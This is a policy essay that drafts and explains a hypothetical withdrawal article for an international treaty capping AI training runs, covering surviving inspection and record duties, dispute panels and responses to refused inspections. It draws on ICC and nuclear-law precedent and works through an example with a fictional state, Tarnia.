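If negotiators can't count on a survival clause to keep states in an agreement, they need one that works after a state leaves. The withdrawal article below illustrates one way to write it. No government or research group has proposed this article, and negotiators could change any of its numbers. It assumes that the agreement caps training runs, that an Inspectorate employs the verifiers, and that a Depositary receives official notices.

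### Notice, surviving duties and what ends

> 1. A Party may withdraw by written notice to the Depositary. Its withdrawal takes effect twelve months after the Depositary receives the notice, if by then the Party has submitted its closing inventory and the Inspectorate has completed the baseline inspection. Otherwise it takes effect when both steps are complete, or eighteen months after the notice, whichever comes first. Until the withdrawal takes effect, the whole Agreement binds the Party, and the Party shall not begin a training run that would produce a covered model.

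The twelve months match the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under Article 127, in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives notice. The added condition has force because, as Helfer notes, an attempt to leave that ignores a treaty's conditions has no legal effect. A government that withheld its inventory would stay under the training cap for up to six more months. It could also change its mind about leaving, as Hungary did when its parliament formally cancelled its planned withdrawal from the ICC in late May 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *A Not So Clean Break* (2026). The baseline would still be useful for ordinary inspections of a state that stayed.

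> 2. Within 30 days of giving notice, the Party shall submit a closing inventory of its data centres, including those under construction; the AI chips it owns, rents or has ordered, in any country; and its covered models. By the same date, it shall deposit a hash commitment for every training record and compute log that lacks one. After that date, it shall deposit one for each new record within seven days. The Inspectorate may select intermediate copies of weights for encrypted storage abroad before the withdrawal takes effect.

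The list includes rented chips because a member could otherwise hide computing power by renting it in another country. Most hash commitments should already exist, since members would deposit them during each training run.

> 3. A covered model is one that the Party trained wholly or partly during membership, using more than 10²² FLOP in that time, and that either the Party trained on shared chips or the Inspectorate exempted from the training cap, paused during training or approved with written conditions on its use. The term includes any derived model that inherits a covered model's weights. It excludes any model whose weights were already public on the day of the notice.

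The cut-off is the day of the notice so that a state can't publish a model during its last year and escape every limit on it. The draft's wording on derived models is narrower than the wording in American nuclear law. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires foreign buyers to accept safeguards on supplied material and equipment, and on nuclear material "used in or produced through the use of" them. The same words in an AI agreement could cover every model that a state had trained with the help of a covered one. The draft therefore covers only models that inherit weights, although this lets a state train a new model on a covered model's outputs.

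> 4. From the day its withdrawal takes effect, the former Party (the leaver) owes each duty in this schedule for the period stated.

| Surviving duty | What the leaver must do | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on further training and use | Not train a covered model with more than 10²³ further FLOP; keep its safeguards in place | 2 years |
| Ban on release | Not publish or transfer a covered model's weights; protect them with the security measures in the annex | 3 years |
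| Inspection of declared data centres | Let verifiers count and locate chips, in three rounds of visits in the first year, two in the second and one in each later year; report within seven days any move of more than 1 per cent of the chips | 3 years, or 5 if on exit it makes no AI chips and can buy only replacements |
| Record retention | Keep all training records and compute logs from its membership | 8 years |
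| Verifier access | Provide visas, entry and escorts for inspections, and for examining records that verifiers have requested in writing | As long as the duty it serves |

The lengths fall within the ranges calculated earlier from chip wear, algorithmic progress and the time it takes to discover breaches. A round is one visit to every site that holds a chip in the random sample, so it counts once against the quota however many sites it includes.

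Investment treaties usually keep a whole set of provisions in force for a single period after termination. The Commonwealth's *Integrating Sustainable Development into International Investment Agreements* describes a model treaty whose provisions remain in force for ten more years for investments "established or acquired prior to termination". In an AI agreement, the same wording would keep the training cap in force after withdrawal.

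Under the Atomic Energy Act, safeguards instead last "so long as" the supplied item remains under the buyer's control, even if the supply agreement ends. If an AI agreement applied this rule to chips that failed at 9 per cent a year, about a quarter of them would still be open to inspection after fourteen and a half years. Model weights do not wear out, so limits on a model might never end.

> 5. These duties remain as they were on the day of the notice. No later decision may widen or lengthen them, except under paragraph 12. The panel in paragraph 8 shall end the limits on a covered model early if a developer with no link to the leaver releases an equally capable one. Only the remaining Parties acting together may release the leaver from a duty.

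A state can then calculate, before it gives notice, the most it could owe. The clause's last sentence prevents an ally of the withdrawing state from excusing that state in a private deal.

> 6. All the leaver's other duties end when its withdrawal takes effect, but it remains liable for earlier breaches. While the duty to keep records lasts, the Inspectorate may open an investigation into an earlier breach by sending the leaver a written notice that names the site, model or training run. The leaver shall keep the relevant records until the investigation ends. The Inspectorate shall end the investigation within twelve months.

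The clause includes the written notice and the time limit because of a dispute over the Rome Statute. Article 127 preserves "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" when a state leaves, but does not define "matter". The Philippines gave notice in March 2018, five weeks after the ICC's prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of killings in its "war on drugs". It left a year later, and judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021.

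Rodrigo Duterte, the country's former president, argued that this was too late. In the ICC Appeals Chamber's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), a majority held that the preliminary examination was enough to preserve the court's jurisdiction. Lordkipanidze (2026), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze*, argued that only the judges' authorisation should count, and that one year was long enough to obtain it. He wrote that the majority's reading would allow the court to trigger its jurisdiction indefinitely. According to GMA News, Duterte's lawyer complained that an investigation might now open "even twenty years down the line". Under the draft AI article, a withdrawing state would know the last day an investigation could open and the last day it could end.

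### Supporting provisions

> 7. In the leaver's territory, the Inspectorate keeps the legal status, powers and immunities it needs to verify the surviving duties. Each Party shall keep in force the domestic laws needed to perform those duties until the last duty ends.

The state consents to these powers when it joins. The ICC Appeals Chamber reasoned similarly that a state is fully aware of what the exit article preserves, both when it joins and when it leaves. The clause's second sentence guards against domestic laws lapsing on withdrawal.

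> 8. The leaver or any Party may refer a dispute about this Article to a panel of three. The leaver shall choose one member, the remaining Parties shall choose another, and those two members shall choose the chair. If a choice is not made within 14 days, the President of the International Court of Justice shall make it. The panel shall decide within 60 days of the referral. Inspections shall continue in the meantime.

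Case Matrix Network records that the drafters of the Rome Statute considered letting the court settle disputes, sending them to an assembly of member states, or including no rule on disputes. An assembly would be a poor choice here because the withdrawing state would have no vote in it. The Inspectorate would also be a poor choice because many disputes would concern its own conduct. The 60-day limit is short because inspections may last only three years.

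> 9. The remaining Parties shall pay for visits and monitoring equipment. The leaver shall pay to store its own records. The Depositary shall hold the deposit each Party paid on joining and refund what is left when the last surviving duty ends.

If the leaver had to pay for visits, it could stop them by failing to pay. Storing its own files would cost it little.

> 10. The Inspectorate shall send the leaver every finding about it 14 days before sending the finding to the Parties, and shall attach the leaver's reply. It shall report a refusal of access at once.

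A withdrawing state could use the 14 days to explain, for example, that a missing chip had failed and that it had the supplier's paperwork for the replacement. It would need access to the findings to know which accusations to answer.

### What the remaining members would owe

> 11. The remaining Parties shall protect the leaver's confidential information for as long as it stays secret, whether or not the leaver complies, and shall not use it to plan an attack. They shall not inspect the leaver more often or more intrusively than they did while it was a member. While the leaver complies, they shall admit its inspectors to an equal number of their own declared data centres, and shall let their companies replace its failed chips with chips of no greater performance.

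Confidentiality can't depend on compliance, because the members already hold the secrets and could end the protection by accusing the leaver of a breach.

A state that has withdrawn is more likely to refuse visits if the duty to accept them is one-sided. Each visit would reduce its secrecy and give it nothing in return, and a government that had campaigned to leave could gain support at home by ending the visits. The other members would also have little to withhold in response, since the agreement would no longer give the state anything. If the visits were reciprocal, the other members could respond to a refusal by ending the state's visits to them.

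The promise to supply chips is the most contentious, because members may not want to equip a state that has just escaped the training cap. Limiting supply to replacements for failed chips is a compromise, because it preserves the leaver's computing power without adding to it. If 9 per cent of a leaver's 100,000 chips failed each year, it could buy 9,000 replacements annually, worth about $270 million at $30,000 each. American nuclear law contains a similar bargain, making continued supply to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on international safeguards.

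These benefits could make leaving more attractive, so they should stay well below those of membership. The draft therefore gives a leaver no vote, no shared chips and no right to buy more chips.

### From notice to the last tail

Suppose a fictional member called Tarnia has 100,000 chips at four declared data centres, which hold 60,000, 25,000, 10,000 and 5,000. It has two covered models that it trained under exemptions: a medical model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, and a driving model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on shared chips. Tarnia can buy new chips from a country outside the agreement, so inspections would last three years.

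| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2031 | The Depositary receives Tarnia's notice |
| 31 March 2031 | Tarnia submits its closing inventory and the missing hash commitments |
| April to September 2031 | Verifiers inspect all four sites. They can't match 400 chips to the register, and Tarnia produces paperwork showing that it replaced them |
| 1 March 2032 | Tarnia leaves. The training cap and its vote end, and every tail begins |
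| April, July and December 2032 | Verifiers make three rounds of visits |
| May and November 2033 | Verifiers make two rounds |
| 15 November 2033 | An unrelated company has released an equally capable driving model, so the panel ends all limits on Tarnia's |
| 1 March 2034 | The limits on further training and use of the medical model end |
| June 2034 | Verifiers make their last round |
| 1 March 2035 | Inspections and the ban on releasing the medical model end |
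| 1 March 2040 | The duty to keep records ends, and Tarnia gets its deposit back |

Tarnia may train above the old cap from its first day outside the agreement. Suppose it moves the 10,000 chips from its third site to a new building in August 2032. It reports the move within seven days, so the remaining members know where to point their satellites, and in December verifiers confirm that the chips have left the third site.

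If the Inspectorate opened an investigation in the last week of February 2040, it would have until the last week of February 2041 to finish. Tarnia could therefore owe duties for at most nine years after leaving, though for the last six it would owe little beyond keeping files and answering requests for them.

### Inspectors turned away in month five

Suppose guards at Tarnia's largest site turn verifiers away on 12 July 2032, in the fifth month after exit. The other members learn of the refusal within a day. Within about three days, they know whether the cameras and power meters are still transmitting. If all four sites are still sending data, the refusal may be a political protest, but a site that has stopped sending data deserves more attention. Over the following weeks, satellite images might show new cooling equipment or lorries at the gates.

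The members' last chip count would be from April. They could not tell whether Tarnia had since moved chips or retrained the medical model, and the refusal would not prove that it had done either. The agreement should still set a short deadline, because Tarnia's declared chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month if they matched the H100. A slower procedure might produce its first response after the run had finished.

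> 12. If the leaver refuses or obstructs access, the Inspectorate shall tell every Party within 24 hours. If the leaver has not admitted verifiers within seven days, the following measures are available until it does:
>
> (a) any Party may suspend sales of AI chips, parts and rented computing to the leaver, and the leaver's visits to that Party's data centres;
>
> (b) any Party may demand the return of chips it supplied to the leaver under the Agreement;
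>
> (c) the Depositary may draw on the leaver's deposit to pay for other monitoring;
>
> (d) the remaining Parties may together raise their own training cap.
>
> The inspection period stops running during a refusal, for up to twelve months in total. These measures end when the inspection period ends. This Article does not authorise force, sabotage or the disclosure of the leaver's secrets.

General international law already lets states respond to a breach with proportionate measures that do not involve force. Naming the measures in the clause avoids an argument about what is proportionate and prevents the withdrawing state from claiming that a halt in chip sales breaks a separate trade agreement between the same states. Nuclear trade provides some precedent. The United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress* reports that the Security Council urged states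 to curb nuclear exports to countries that had stopped complying with safeguards. The Atomic Energy Act requires most supply agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement. A state that has turned inspectors away is unlikely to return its chips, but the demand could make them harder to resell or repair.

Raising the cap would be the most dangerous response because it would weaken the agreement for everyone, but if the cap stayed put, members that feared falling behind might leave too. The draft clause excludes force because a state that has left may lawfully train above the cap, so its refusal of a visit is not evidence of a forbidden run. By contrast, *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It, from the earlier version of the MIRI draft, keeps Protective Actions available against a former member.

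In Tarnia's case, the seven days end on 19 July. On 20 July, several members suspend sales and Tarnia refers the dispute to the panel, which decides by 18 September. If Tarnia readmits verifiers on 3 October, they recount the chips, sales resume, and inspections end on 23 May 2035 instead of 1 March, to make up for the 83 days lost. If it never readmits them, the measures end on 1 March 2036. The halt in sales would hurt Tarnia less than it would most withdrawing states, because Tarnia has another supplier.

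### Signs of a badly drafted clause

- It keeps "the provisions of this agreement" in force without listing them, so the training cap survives too.
- Its key terms have no definition, or differ between languages. Duterte's lawyers argued that other language versions of Article 127 used narrower words than the English "matter". The judges adopted the broad meaning because it best fitted the statute's purpose, so a leaver can't rely on a narrower text in its own language.
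- It lets others treat cooperation as a legal concession. A lower chamber of the ICC cited the Philippines' surrender of Duterte as support for the court's jurisdiction. The Appeals Chamber rejected this inference, partly because Philippine representatives had denied that the court had jurisdiction. An AI agreement should state that a leaver concedes nothing by admitting verifiers, or its lawyers may advise it to turn them away.
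- It has no rule on side deals such as Schaugg and Nikièma's model agreement, which would spare only arbitrations that had already begun.
- It leaves the dates open to argument. Helfer notes that the day a notice takes effect depends on whether the treaty counts in days or months. The Depositary should publish the exit date and the last day of each duty as soon as it receives the notice.
- It preserves a duty without the means to perform it, such as inspections without visas or records without anyone entitled to read them.
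- It sets no consequence for refusal, or only one so severe that no government would use it.
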